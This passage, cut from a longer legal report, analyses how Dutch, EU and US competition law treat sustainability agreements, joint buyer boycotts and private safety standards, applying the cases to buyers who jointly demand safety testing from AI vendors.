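Outdoor access had a weight of 0.625 and a one-euro price cut had a weight of 0.284, so consumers valued outdoor access at about €2.20 per 500 grams of fillet. By the same method, an extra day of life was worth 2.3 cents and one fewer bird per square metre was worth 11.2 cents. The Chicken of Tomorrow offered five more days of life and two fewer birds per square metre, which together were worth 34 cents per 500 grams, or 68 cents per kilogram.

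The economists valued the environmental benefits by multiplying the avoided emissions by shadow prices, which estimate what a kilogram of pollution costs society or what it costs to prevent. They used about €13 per kilogram for ammonia and €45 for fine dust. They counted no public health benefit, because farmers would meet the antibiotics target without the agreement.

| Effect of the agreement | Euros per kilogram of fillet |
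|---|---|
| Animal welfare | +0.68 |
| Environment | +0.14 |
| Public health | 0 |
| Added cost | −1.46 |
| Net result for consumers | −0.64 |

ACM concluded that the plan failed the first two conditions for exemption. It also thought the agreement was probably unnecessary, because supermarkets already competed on animal welfare, and it questioned whether enough competition would remain.

Some choices in the calculation counted against the plan. The experiment left out the straw and the extra darkness, so the 68 cents included nothing for them. The economists also assigned the whole added cost to the fillet, and none to the legs or wings. If other cuts had carried 44% of it, fillet buyers would have broken even. In Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen*, the poultry economist Van Horne also objected that consumers know too little to judge animal welfare and that experts at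 Wageningen University rated the plan much more highly. But the Wageningen experts whom Mulder and colleagues consulted expected a slight improvement at most.

The survey may also have overstated how much consumers would pay for the plan. Respondents said they would pay almost €12 a kilogram extra for chicken with one star from the animal welfare label Better Life, mainly because those birds could go outdoors and were always fully stunned. Shops charged only about €3 extra, yet few people bought it. ACM blamed poor information. It is at least as likely that respondents overstated what they would pay in a shop, in which case the 68 cents is probably too high as well.

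In *Valuing Sustainability*, the economist van der Veer (2015) found the method useful but was not convinced that supermarkets could have acted alone. Better chicken was a niche product for shoppers who cared less about price, while supermarkets competed fiercely on the cheapest kind. A chain that replaced its cheapest chicken before its rivals did could lose many customers.

Five years later, in September 2020, ACM reported in *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* that virtually all chicken on sale in the supermarkets exceeded the planned standard, without any agreement. Chicken with an independent label had almost doubled its market share between 2014 and 2018. This weakens van der Veer's objection, at least for chicken, although the publicity around the failed plan may have pushed the supermarkets to improve.

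### From draft guidelines to a policy rule

ACM recalled in *Welzijn kip van nu en Kip van Morgen* that the 2015 analysis set off a wide debate about whether competition law was holding back sustainability. ACM responded with draft guidelines in July 2020 and a second draft in January 2021. Raedts, van den Berg and Pliego Selie (2020) welcomed the first draft as "a new dawn" for sustainability agreements in *ACM Guidelines on competition law and sustainability*.

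ACM's second draft, *Guidelines Sustainability agreements*, introduced a special category, the environmental-damage agreement. These agreements reduce harm that a product's price does not reflect, such as emissions or wasted raw materials. If an agreement of this kind also efficiently helped to meet a national or international standard, or a concrete policy goal, ACM did not require full compensation for the product's buyers. It reasoned that the buyers' demand creates the problem and that they benefit as much as everyone else.

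In one of ACM's examples, five producers agree to become carbon-neutral within five years, which raises their prices by 7%. The buyers of the end product make up 30% of the Dutch population, and their share of the environmental benefit does not cover the price rise. ACM would count the benefit to all of Dutch society, so the agreement would pass.

ACM still insisted on full compensation for consumers when agreements concerned working conditions, animal welfare or human rights. In another example, slaughterhouses with 80% of Dutch pork sales agree on better conditions for pigs. The price of pork rises by 10% at first and is still slightly less than 5% higher after ten years, but consumers are willing to pay only 3% more for the improvement. The agreement fails for the same reason as the Chicken of Tomorrow.

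According to Kuipers, Beetstra and van Roosmalen (2023), in *Sustainability and Competition*, the two drafts were mostly meant to persuade the Commission to read the law more leniently. They succeeded only in part, since the Commission kept its requirement of full compensation. ACM announced in June 2023 that it would align its approach with the Commission's (*European Commission publishes new guidelines on competition and sustainability*, 2023). Most Dutch initiatives affect trade between member states, so EU law usually applies to them too. ACM planned to deal with remaining differences by choosing which cases to pursue.

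ACM conceded two points from its 2021 draft. Under the draft, an environmental agreement could be lawful even if it left customers partly uncompensated. Under the policy rule, ACM no longer asserts that such an agreement is lawful, and only undertakes not to pursue it. The draft also let companies with a combined market share of up to 30% justify an agreement without quantifying its costs and benefits. The Commission's guidelines, which ACM now follows, do not include this option.

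### Complying with rules that nobody fully enforces

The first situation in which ACM will not act is when companies agree to comply with a binding national or European sustainability rule that is not fully implemented or enforced. The Commission takes this approach to binding international treaties, and ACM extends it to national and European law, as Kuipers and colleagues explain. In both cases, the rule must be sufficiently precise, and compliance must be the agreement's only aim. An agreement to comply with the EU's AI Act would presumably qualify only if the Act's duties also counted as sustainability rules.

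ACM applied this part of the policy rule on the day it published the rule. Waste collectors wanted to agree to always offer new business customers a contract with at least two separate waste streams, such as organic and residual waste. This matched a legal duty to separate waste, and ACM expected the plan to have a negligible effect on the small group of customers not under that duty.

In an example of such an agreement in the 2021 draft, wood processors with 90% of the Dutch market agree to buy only from regions on a jointly managed "green list", so that their wood complies with the laws of the countries where it grows. ACM accepted the list and two extra terms, a common label and a joint fund to pay for monitoring. It objected to the processors publishing their suppliers' names, because this could reveal sensitive information to competitors, and suggested sending the names to a central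 organisation instead. It also rejected a fixed surcharge on the selling price, because each company could decide for itself whether to pass on its costs.

### Agreements that reduce environmental damage

The second situation preserves part of the 2021 approach. ACM will stop looking into an environmental-damage agreement if its initial investigation indicates that:

1. the agreement achieves an environmental goal, such as lower CO₂ emissions, efficiently;
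2. the agreement is necessary for the environmental benefits;
3. those benefits sufficiently outweigh the possible harm to competition;
4. consumers in the affected market receive an appreciable and objective part of the benefits;
5. enough competition remains.

It is enough for ACM that necessity and the balance of benefits are plausible, whereas the exemption requires proof.

If only a tenth of the population buys varnish, the hypothetical varnish agreement fails the Commission's test. ACM might still not act against it, because the total health benefit is more than three times the added cost and customers recover a third of the extra they pay. Whether a third is "appreciable" is a matter of judgement.

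Buyers cannot use this situation for a standard on labour, animal welfare or product safety. It would not help the Chicken of Tomorrow plan either, because most of the plan's benefits concerned animal welfare and the economists had already counted the full environmental benefit to society in their 14 cents.

Neither situation protects companies from action by anyone but ACM. ACM's *Businesses can collaborate in order to achieve sustainability goals* explains that a policy rule sets out how the authority will use its own powers, whereas a guidance document interprets the law. The Commission could still investigate the varnish makers, and so could another country's authority if the agreement affected its market. A customer could also sue in a Dutch court, which would have to apply all four conditions of Article 101(3). If the agreement did not meet all four, it would be void even though ACM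 had chosen not to pursue it.

### The garden centres' boycott

ACM had applied the reasoning behind the first situation before the policy rule existed. In September 2022, it accepted an agreement among garden centres to refuse plants from growers that used illegal pesticides. Growers who broke the law had lower costs than those who obeyed it, and certification labels had not stopped the illegal use. The participants, including the chains Intratuin and Praxis, represented about 70% of the retail market for ornamental plants and flowers.

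Accredited laboratories test plants at random for the garden centres. If a laboratory finds an illegal pesticide, the retailer that bought the plants stops buying from the grower, unless it turns out that the grower didn't use the pesticide and it reached the plants some other way, such as on the wind. If a laboratory finds illegal substances on the same grower's plants again, all the participants refuse the plants, and the Dutch food and product safety regulator learns of the suspected offence. The grower can resume sales after showing what it has done to stop using the pesticide and passing a new test.

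ACM allowed the retailers' agreement on illegal pesticides because the competition rules "are not meant to protect illicit competition". ACM's *Letter in response to sustainability initiative about reduction of illegal pesticides* adds that such arrangements must be open and transparent and go no further than curbing the illegal products or methods, and that retailers must decide very carefully before excluding a supplier. The retailers exchanged no competition-sensitive information. Since ACM did not consider the agreement anti-competitive, it did not examine whether an exemption would apply. Its chairman, Martijn Snoep, warned that agreements to exclude suppliers are "usually at odds with the competition rules".

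This is hard to reconcile fully with the Akcenta judgment, in which the currency trader's alleged illegality did not excuse the Slovak banks' boycott. There are good reasons to treat the garden centres differently, since they do not compete with the growers, whereas the banks were removing a rival. The garden centres also had laboratory results, involved the regulator and gave growers a way to resume supplying them. But a court that applied the Slovak judgment strictly could still ask why retailers were punishing growers for offences that the regulator could have dealt with.

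In February 2025, ACM reported in its *Impact assessment of sustainability initiative in garden retail sector* that garden centres or their association had confronted growers six times. They had not yet found illegal substances twice on the same grower's plants, so they had never used the collective ban.

The effect on pesticides was unclear. The participants' own tests found fewer illegal substances, but the decline seems to have begun just before the sanctions took effect, and the regulator's inspections, which used different test methods, showed no improvement. ACM saw no sign that plants had become more expensive, but it had not analysed prices statistically or checked whether growers were selling the contaminated plants elsewhere.

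ACM's reasoning depends on the growers' methods being illegal. Garden centres that boycotted growers for using a harmful but legal pesticide would have needed another justification. So would customers that jointly refused to buy from an AI vendor because it skipped a test that no law requires.

### Asking ACM in advance

Companies that are unsure of their own assessment can ask ACM for informal guidance, and ACM prefers that they do so early. According to its 2021 description of the procedure, ACM relies on public information and what the companies submit, without starting an investigation, so the reliability of its answer depends on the accuracy of their account. ACM publishes its assessments, leaving out confidential business data.

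A request needs to include evidence as well as a description of the plan. Soft-drink suppliers and supermarkets wanted to remove the plastic handles from packs of bottles. Before Coca-Cola approached ACM, they had assessed the plan themselves and commissioned a market study, which showed that the handles played no significant part in competition, according to De Brauw's *Dutch competition authority willing to walk the talk on sustainability agreements* (2022). ACM approved the plan, partly because each supplier would decide for itself when and how to remove them.

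ACM can answer fairly quickly. Its *Informele beoordeling onderzoek retourkosten webwinkels* concerns a joint study by three to five web shops of what happens when customers have to pay for returns. ACM discussed the study with the web shops' trade association on 1 June 2026 and announced its approval on 23 July.

In the 2021 draft, ACM promised not to fine companies if they had discussed their agreement with it well in advance and it had seen no major risks at the time. It made the same promise to companies that published their agreement and followed the guidelines in good faith. In both cases, companies had to adjust the agreement promptly if ACM later found a problem. The policy rule also sets out two situations in which ACM will not impose fines, and companies need to meet the conditions of only one. Neither the policy rule nor informal guidance binds the courts, the Commission or other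 authorities.

ACM's list of its announcements since October 2023 includes no refusals, though companies may drop weak plans before ACM publishes anything. In 2024 ACM approved cooperation on recycling coffee capsules and on banks' sustainability reports, and it endorsed an initiative by asphalt producers, which Rampersad and Chatelin (2025), in *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2024*, count among its efforts to encourage a sustainable economy. In 2026 it has cleared a deposit scheme for brick pallets, cooperation between thrift shops and a programme to build cleaner ships.

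ACM was less accommodating about prices. In 2023, supermarkets wanted to agree on a fixed surcharge for disposable plastic cups and food containers, which a new law forbade them to give away. ACM saw no need for them to set the amount together, as it explained in *No need for collective price-fixing agreements among supermarkets about plastic packaging*.

Two agreements that ACM approved in 2025 concern companies' supply chains, so they are closer to what a buying group might want. In February, ACM accepted an agreement among natural stone companies to counter harm to people, animals and the environment throughout their supply chains. ACM's *Collaboration in natural stone sector helps companies make production chain more sustainable* reports that the authority found no adverse effects on the companies' customers, such as higher prices. In November, ACM approved a similar agreement in the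 metal industry that also includes trade unions and civil society groups. According to Arnold & Porter's *Dutch Competition Authority Issues Positive Guidance on Sustainability Collaboration* (2025), the participants commit to identifying and assessing risks of such harm. They must also make measurable progress, but ACM notes that the amount required depends partly on a company's size.

Kuipers and colleagues thought in 2023 that most of the plans ACM had approved under its drafts would have been lawful without them. Snoep did not expect more ground-breaking cases under the current rules either. He said that many green initiatives end early because they are hard to put into practice, but that companies can at least no longer blame competition law.

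## When US law treats a joint refusal to buy as a boycott

ACM accepted the garden centres' boycott because the growers they excluded had used illegal pesticides. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar justification in 1941, when it condemned nearly every boycott by businesses. Since 1985 it has applied the per se rule to a smaller group of boycotts, most of them aimed at the participants' own rivals. Courts judge the others under the rule of reason. But the Court is not much more willing than it was in 1941 to accept good intentions as a justification.

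### How the per se rule grew

Buyers organised the boycott in Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association, the 1914 case about a list of wholesalers that sold directly to consumers. According to Justice Day (1914), a retailer that lost a customer to a wholesaler could complain to the secretary of its association, who investigated. The directors listed the wholesaler only if it regularly sold to consumers, and it could get off the list by assuring the secretary that it had stopped.

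This care did not help the retailers. The wholesalers supplied them but also competed with them for builders' and contractors' business, and the retailers circulated the list to end that competition. Buyers with a safety standard can also let a refused supplier regain their business, but they ask it for a safer product, whereas the lumber retailers asked the wholesalers to leave local customers to them.

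Day also objected that a listed wholesaler lost the business of retailers with whom it had no dispute. The associations argued that they were protecting local lumber yards, which served the public. Day answered that Congress had outlawed undue restraints on competition, and that private groups had to accept its decision.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators' Guild of America, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941) concerned 176 makers of women's clothes who complained that cheaper rivals were copying their designs. Neither patents nor copyright protected the designs, so the makers, with support from textile companies, refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies. About 12,000 shops agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because the makers' guild threatened to cut off their supplies.

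The guild sent shoppers to inspect the stores, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, and audited its members' books. It listed uncooperative shops on red cards and fined members that sold to them. Its members made more than 60% of the women's garments that sold for $10.75 or more wholesale, so most shops needed some of their dresses. The Court upheld the FTC's order to stop, although the FTC had not found that the guild fixed prices, limited production or lowered quality.

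The rule sounded almost absolute by the time of Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores (1959). Klor's sold household appliances in San Francisco, next door to a branch of the Broadway-Hale department store chain. It claimed that the chain had used its buying power to get ten manufacturers and their distributors to stop supplying Klor's, or to supply it only on much worse terms. The defendants did not deny this, but argued that customers had lost nothing because hundreds of other shops in the area sold appliances, some within a few blocks.

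Two lower courts accepted that argument and treated the case as a private quarrel, but Justice Black, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected it. He wrote that group boycotts had long been "in the forbidden category" and that neither a reasonable motive nor the victim's small size could make them legal, because a monopoly can grow by eliminating small businesses one at a time. Read literally, his opinion would bar the example coalition from jointly refusing to buy from even one minor vendor.

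### How Northwest Wholesale Stationers confined the rule

The Court had a good opportunity to narrow the rule in 1985, because the boycott in Northwest Wholesale Stationers was mild. The office-supply cooperative had expelled Pacific Stationery, which sold to other retailers as well as to the public. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same price as members, but it lost the yearly rebate, which was worth about $10,000 in its last year of membership, when its total sales were about $7.6 million.

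Pacific said the members had expelled it as punishment for running a wholesale business. The cooperative said Pacific had broken its rules by failing to report a change of ownership. An appeals court applied the per se rule because the cooperative had not given Pacific a hearing.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that the lack of a hearing was irrelevant. A fair procedure cannot save a boycott that is illegal per se, and an unfair one cannot make a lawful refusal illegal. The Court then looked back at the boycotts it had condemned and found that they tended to have these features:

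1. The participants tried to disadvantage competitors, either by refusing to deal with them or by pressing suppliers or customers to refuse.
2. The boycott cut the target off from something it needed to compete, such as wholesale supplies or, in one case, a product certification.
3. The participants held a dominant position in the market.
4. They had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market more efficient or competitive.

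A boycott can fall under the per se rule without having all four features. The Court did not say how many are enough, but comparing Northwest with the older cases gives some idea.

| Case | Was the target a rival? | Power over the target | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern States | Yes, for sales to builders and contractors | Hundreds of retailers in seven states and Washington, DC | None the Court accepted |
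| Fashion Originators' Guild | Yes, makers of cheaper copies | Over 60% of the more expensive garments | The Court refused to consider any |
| Klor's | Yes, a neighbouring shop | Ten manufacturers, including well-known brands | None offered |
| Northwest | Yes, a fellow retailer | Not shown | Cheaper purchasing and warehousing |

Pacific competed with the cooperative's members, but that alone did not trigger the per se rule. Pacific had not tried to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors needed, so the Court sent the case back to the appeals court for review under the rule of reason.

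Two footnotes limit how much this reassures a buying group. In one, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the per se rule may apply even to a group that still deals with a competitor, if it does so on terms that put the competitor at a severe disadvantage. In the other, it called Pacific's claim of retaliation potentially "more troubling" and said that a court might infer a harmful purpose from an expulsion that had little to do with the cooperative's legitimate work. A court would still examine that claim under the rule of reason.

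### Boycotts of customers and suppliers

A year later, in Indiana Federation of Dentists (1986), the Court considered a boycott of insurers rather than rivals. Dental insurers wanted to see patients' X-rays before paying, to check whether treatment was necessary, and a group of dentists agreed not to send them. The Court warned against expanding the category of group boycotts indiscriminately. It said it had generally confined the per se rule to cases where firms with market power boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. The Court applied the rule of reason because the dentists were not trying to keep the insurers from dealing with other dentists.

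The dentists lost anyway. The FTC had found that insurers could not get X-rays in towns where most dentists belonged to the group, whereas dentists competing for patients would normally have reason to cooperate with insurers. Given this evidence of actual harm, the Court did not require a detailed study of the market. Lawyers call this shortened analysis a "quick look". Buyers who escape the per se rule may therefore still lose quickly if their agreement plainly removes something competition would have provided.

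*NYNEX Corporation v. Discon, Incorporated* (Breyer, 1998) concerned a single buyer's decision to change suppliers. Discon removed obsolete equipment for telephone companies. A purchasing subsidiary of NYNEX, the regional telephone company for New York and New England, dropped Discon in favour of a competitor. Discon alleged that the competitor charged more, that NYNEX passed the cost on to telephone customers through regulated rates, and that the competitor secretly returned part of the money at the end of the year.

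According to the law firm Arent Fox's *NYNEX Corp. v. Discon, Inc*, the appeals court thought that NYNEX's agreement with a supplier might be an illegal boycott under Klor's if its only purpose was to stifle competition. The U.S. Supreme Court (1998) reversed that ruling. It said that its earlier decisions limited the per se rule for boycotts to "horizontal agreements among direct competitors", and NYNEX had only made an agreement with a supplier. Discon therefore had to prove harm to competition, not just that it had lost a customer.

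In NYNEX, the Supreme Court read Klor's as a case about rival manufacturers that agreed with one another to cut off a shop. A single buyer that switches suppliers for a poor or even dishonest reason may break other laws, but it is not taking part in a group boycott. NYNEX is less helpful to buyers who agree to switch together, because their agreement is horizontal. If the coalition's four banks promised one another to drop a vendor, they could not rely on NYNEX to avoid the per se rule.

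### The steps of the rule of reason

Courts once had little structure for applying the rule of reason. In a speech on horizontal agreements, the U.S. Department of Justice quoted the Supreme Court's instructions from 1918, which told judges to consider the facts peculiar to the business and its condition before and after the restraint. The Court set out a more orderly method in Ohio v. American Express (2018) and applied it again in NCAA v. Alston (2021):

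1. The plaintiff must prove that the agreement substantially harms competition in a relevant market. It can do this directly, with evidence of higher prices, lower output or worse quality, or indirectly, by proving that the defendants have market power and offering some evidence that the agreement harms competition.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show that the agreement has a benefit for competition.
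3. If they do, the plaintiff must show that they could reasonably have achieved that benefit in a way that restricted competition less.

Some appeals courts add a final step, in which they weigh the remaining harm against the benefit.

Suppose warehouse operators agree to buy only forklifts fitted with a collision sensor, and a manufacturer that doesn't fit them sues. If the operators buy 10% of the forklifts in the region, the manufacturer will probably fail at the first step, because it can sell to everyone else. If they buy 70%, the manufacturer has a better chance. It might show that two manufacturers left the market and that the price of a forklift rose from $30,000 to $33,000. The operators would reply that $1,000 of the increase pays for the sensor, which makes the forklift a better product, so only the other $2,000 can indicate weaker competition.

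At the second step, the operators could try to show that no manufacturer would develop a sensor until enough customers had committed to buying one, and that their agreement therefore brought a new product to market. At the third step, the manufacturer could answer that a public label would have created the same demand while leaving each operator free to choose.

The order matters because a defendant may never have to justify its agreement. The third step is also easier on defendants than EU law, which requires the companies to prove that a less restrictive method would not have worked.

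### Why a worthy purpose is a weak defence

The dress designers in Fashion Originators' Guild argued that copying was wrongful and that their boycott protected manufacturers, workers, shops and customers from it. The FTC declined to hear much of their evidence, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that it did not need to. The Court said the designers could not have joined together to suppress copying even if it had been unlawful in every state. It objected that the guild had become "an extra-governmental agency" with its own rules, courts and punishments.

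The dentists made a similar argument in 1986, saying that Indiana law might forbid insurers to evaluate X-rays without a dentist. The Court replied that the fact that a practice may be illegal does not by itself justify collusion to prevent it. An American court would probably judge the Dutch garden centres under the rule of reason, since growers are not their rivals. But the garden centres would have to explain how their boycott helped competition, not just point to the growers' illegal pesticides.

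The U.S. Supreme Court has also rejected safety as a defence. In *Professional Engineers* (1978), a national society forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to design bridges and buildings badly, endangering the public. The Court refused to consider whether this was true. It later repeated in *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that the Sherman Act rests on Congress's judgment that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety, so defendants cannot ask a judge to make an exception for their industry.

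Competition does not always produce safe products, especially when customers cannot see the danger or when the harm falls on other people. The Court did not deny this, but it left exceptions to Congress, which can regulate an industry or exempt it from antitrust law. If judges made the exceptions, they would have to decide how much danger justifies how much loss of competition, and cartels would have a reason to describe their products as hazardous.

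Buyers can still raise safety if they connect it to competition. If they argue that nobody should be able to choose an untested product, they repeat the engineers' mistake. They have a better argument if customers cannot tell safe products from unsafe ones, because a common test would then let suppliers compete on safety. This argument supports publishing a standard more strongly than promising to refuse every supplier that fails it, because customers could use the test results without any such promise.

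The lawyers in the 1990 case had an especially sympathetic cause. About 100 of them regularly defended people in Washington, DC, who could not afford a lawyer. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour for other work, and had not raised these rates since 1970, according to the Federal Trade Commission. In September 1983 about 90% of the group stopped taking new cases. Within ten days, officials feared the criminal courts would collapse, and the city agreed to pay $35 an hour.

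The FTC's administrative law judge wanted to dismiss the case because he thought the boycott had done no harm. The commissioners disagreed, since the city would have to spend another $4 million to $5 million a year. The U.S. Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low, that the increase had led to better representation and that the city would not have acted without the boycott. It still held that the boycott was illegal per se, because the lawyers were competitors who had fixed prices by agreeing to withhold their services until they received a higher price.

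The lawyers also relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the right to petition the government. The appeals court partly agreed with them in *Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association v. Federal Trade Commission*, in an opinion by Ginsburg. Because the boycott also conveyed a political message, the court said the FTC had to prove that the lawyers had market power.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected an exception for expressive boycotts because every boycott carries a message, if only that the participants will not do business until they get what they want. The exception would therefore cover nearly all boycotts. The Court compared the per se rule to a ban on stunt flying over crowded areas, which the authorities may enforce against a skilled pilot who hurts nobody, even one who is trailing a political banner.

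Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, disagreed with this part of the decision. He argued that boycotts have a long history as political communication and that the government should have to prove harm before it punishes one. He reasoned that if a group without market power gets a city to act, it has probably done so by persuasion. The majority answered in a footnote that he had virtually ignored the price fixing, and that the group boycotts he cited did not involve prices. The footnote is useful to buyers who do not fix prices, because it leaves open whether the per se rule applies to an expressive boycott that does not involve prices.

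Companies may campaign together for a change in the law, even one that would damage their competitors. The Supreme Court established this in Noerr (1961), a case about railroads that had run a publicity campaign against truckers. The lawyers could lobby the city and explain their case to the press, but they could not stop work together to force the city to act. AI customers could likewise jointly ask a legislature to require safety testing without relying on any special defence for boycotts.

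### Political boycotts

Courts have protected some boycotts as political action. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand racial equality from local government and business leaders. The merchants sued them under state law for lost earnings. In NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott. The residents could put economic pressure on the merchants because they were seeking rights the Constitution already guaranteed them, not a commercial advantage.

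An appeals court had reached a similar result under the Sherman Act in Missouri v. National Organization for Women (1980). The organisation, known as NOW, asked associations not to hold conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equal rights for women. Missouri sued because its hotels and restaurants were losing business. The court held, by two votes to one, that the Sherman Act did not reach a political campaign of this kind, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

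The First Amendment encyclopedia published by Middle Tennessee State University attributes the different results for the Mississippi residents and the Washington lawyers to their goals. The lawyers wanted more money, while the residents, as the U.S. Supreme Court put it, "sought no special advantage for themselves". The participants' place in the market also matters. The Court had already explained in Allied Tube (1988) that Claiborne does not protect business competitors who "stand to profit financially from a lessening of competition in the boycotted market". The Mississippi boycotters were consumers and had nothing to gain from having fewer shops.

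A boycott can fall outside this protection even if its motives are sincere. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, an American dockworkers' union refused to handle Soviet cargo. The union wanted nothing for its members, but the Supreme Court held in 1982 that it had broken the labour laws against boycotts that hurt neutral businesses. In the lawyers' case, the Court warned that if sincerity were enough, government contractors could evade antitrust law by relying on their own theories of what the Constitution requires.

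Citizens and campaign groups that seek political change and do not compete with their targets therefore have the clearest protection. Competitors who want better prices have the least. Companies that refuse a supplier on ethical grounds fall between the two, but the Court has not said exactly where. Their case is stronger if they want a change in the law or public policy than if they want better terms for their own purchases.

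### Buyers who refuse a supplier that is not their rival

Buyers who insist on safety tests may gain nothing from driving a supplier out of business. If an AI vendor closes because twelve customers have left it, the remaining vendors face less competition and can charge those customers more. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a joint refusal to buy is a per se illegal boycott when the buyers neither benefit from a supplier's closure nor gain a price advantage.

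The Supreme Court's more recent decisions suggest that a joint refusal to buy is not per se illegal when the buyers do not compete with the vendor. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the first feature the Court listed of per se illegal boycotts was an attempt to disadvantage competitors. In *Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the Court applied the rule of reason to dentists who jointly refused to give x-rays to insurers, which were not their competitors. Buyers also have a plausible argument that their agreement improves the market if they want a product that no single customer could persuade vendors to supply.

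A refused vendor could point out that the Court has narrowed Klor's but never overruled it, and that Black's opinion condemned concerted refusals by traders to deal with other traders without requiring the traders to be rivals. The phrase "horizontal agreements among direct competitors" in NYNEX describes the companies that make the agreement, so it would cover four competing banks whether or not the vendor competed with them. The phrase fits less well if the buyers are a bank and a hospital, which may compete for computing capacity but not for customers.

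The vendor could also argue that the safety requirement is price fixing. In Catalano (1980), beer wholesalers agreed to stop giving retailers short-term credit. The Court treated this as price fixing, because a customer who must pay at once in effect pays more. Similarly, buyers who made vendors pay for a test and forbade them to raise prices would in effect have agreed to pay less. The comparison is much weaker if each vendor can charge for the test and each buyer negotiates its own price.

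A court would probably apply the rule of reason to buyers who left prices alone and did not compete with the vendor. It would have less reason to do so if one of the buyers was developing a rival AI service, or if the group pressed other customers to join the refusal. Under the rule of reason, the outcome would depend largely on how easily the vendor could find other customers, so a coalition with 12% of purchases would be in a stronger position than one with 35%.

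The First Amendment may not protect the buyers. The closest precedent is the associations that stayed away from Missouri, which were also customers that did not compete with the businesses they avoided and were not seeking a discount. But they wanted a constitutional amendment, whereas AI customers who demand tested models want a better product for their own use. X Corp.'s suit against the World Federation of Advertisers, whose members buy advertising and mostly do not run social networks, raises a related question.

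## Safety standards and certification under US antitrust law

Under US law, a group takes much less risk by publishing a safety standard than by organising a boycott, as long as it doesn't promise to refuse products that fail the standard. Courts judge most private safety standards under the rule of reason, even when a product that fails one loses most of its customers. In the three leading cases that the excluded company won, its competitors had clearly influenced the decision or were alleged to have done so.

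### Why courts accept standards that exclude products

Justice Brennan wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) that companies that agree on a product standard implicitly agree not to make, distribute or buy certain products. He quoted a treatise on how this can harm competition: customers may lose a product they wanted, manufacturers may stop competing on quality, rivals may be shut out, and products may become so alike that sellers can easily monitor one another's prices.

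But customers who cannot test a boiler or an electrical cable themselves can compare products more easily if experts have tested them all in the same way. A new manufacturer can use the results to show that its product is as safe as a famous brand's. Brennan accepted that safety standards can greatly benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure prevents members with a financial interest from biasing them. Most lower courts had applied the rule of reason because of these possible benefits.

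### The burner without a seal

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961) concerned a small manufacturer of ceramic gas burners for heating buildings. The American Gas Association tested burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant submitted its burner twice but did not get the seal. It claimed that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved models, that the tests were not objective, and that rival manufacturers influenced them.

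Radiant sued the association and ten of its members: six burner manufacturers, two pipeline companies and two gas distributors in northern Illinois. It said the distributors refused to supply gas for burners without the seal, so potential customers would not buy them.

Two lower courts dismissed the case. The appeals court reasoned that Radiant had not alleged any harm to the public, because it had not shown that sales of burners had fallen noticeably or that customers had lost a superior product. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in a short unsigned opinion. Relying on Klor's, it held that a conspiracy to refuse gas was illegal by its nature, even if the victim was so small that its loss would not affect the economy.

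The Court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it assumed that Radiant's allegations were true and made no finding on whether the tests were biased or the burner was safe. Its reasoning rested mainly on the refusal to supply gas, which made the burner unsaleable "whatever may be [its] virtues". If the association had only withheld its seal, Radiant could still have tried to persuade customers that the seal did not matter.

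### The competitor on the committee

In American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel (1982), the Supreme Court considered a standards body that had not told anyone to refuse a product. The society had over 90,000 members and published more than 400 advisory codes. Although the codes were only advisory, 46 states had adopted the one for boilers.

One section of that code covered devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971, Hydrolevel, a newer company whose device included a time delay, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, a gas company in Brooklyn.

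John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this section of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking whether a device with a time delay complied, and worded it to get a negative answer. McDonnell & Miller sent the letter to the society, and the society's staff passed it to the chairman. He could reply without consulting the rest of the subcommittee if he treated the reply as "unofficial", so he answered the letter himself, and a staff member sent his answer on the society's stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code.

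Hydrolevel complained, but by the time the subcommittee considered the complaint, James had become the subcommittee's chairman. The subcommittee voted to confirm part of the original answer. James's role in drafting the letter became public only in 1975, when he testified at a Senate hearing. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets, except its legal claim, for salvage value.

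The society argued that it should not be liable because it had neither approved the scheme nor benefited from it. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It reasoned that the letter caused harm because customers trusted the society, regardless of who profited. If the society were liable only for what it knowingly approved, it would have a reason to supervise its volunteers as little as possible. Its non-profit status did not protect it either. After a second trial over damages, the society settled for $4.75 million.

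The Court criticised the society for letting one person interpret the code without meaningful safeguards. It also noted that nobody was challenging a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support in health or safety. A standards body that rejects a product in good faith is therefore in a much better legal position than this one was.

### The packed vote

Allied Tube concerned the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association revises every three years. Many state and local governments adopted the code into law with little or no change, and many insurers, inspectors and contractors rejected products that did not comply with it. The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that holds electrical wires. A manufacturer of plastic conduit asked the association to approve its product too.

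Plastic conduit was flexible and, according to its manufacturer, cheaper to install, but there was some scientific evidence that it might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting to pass.

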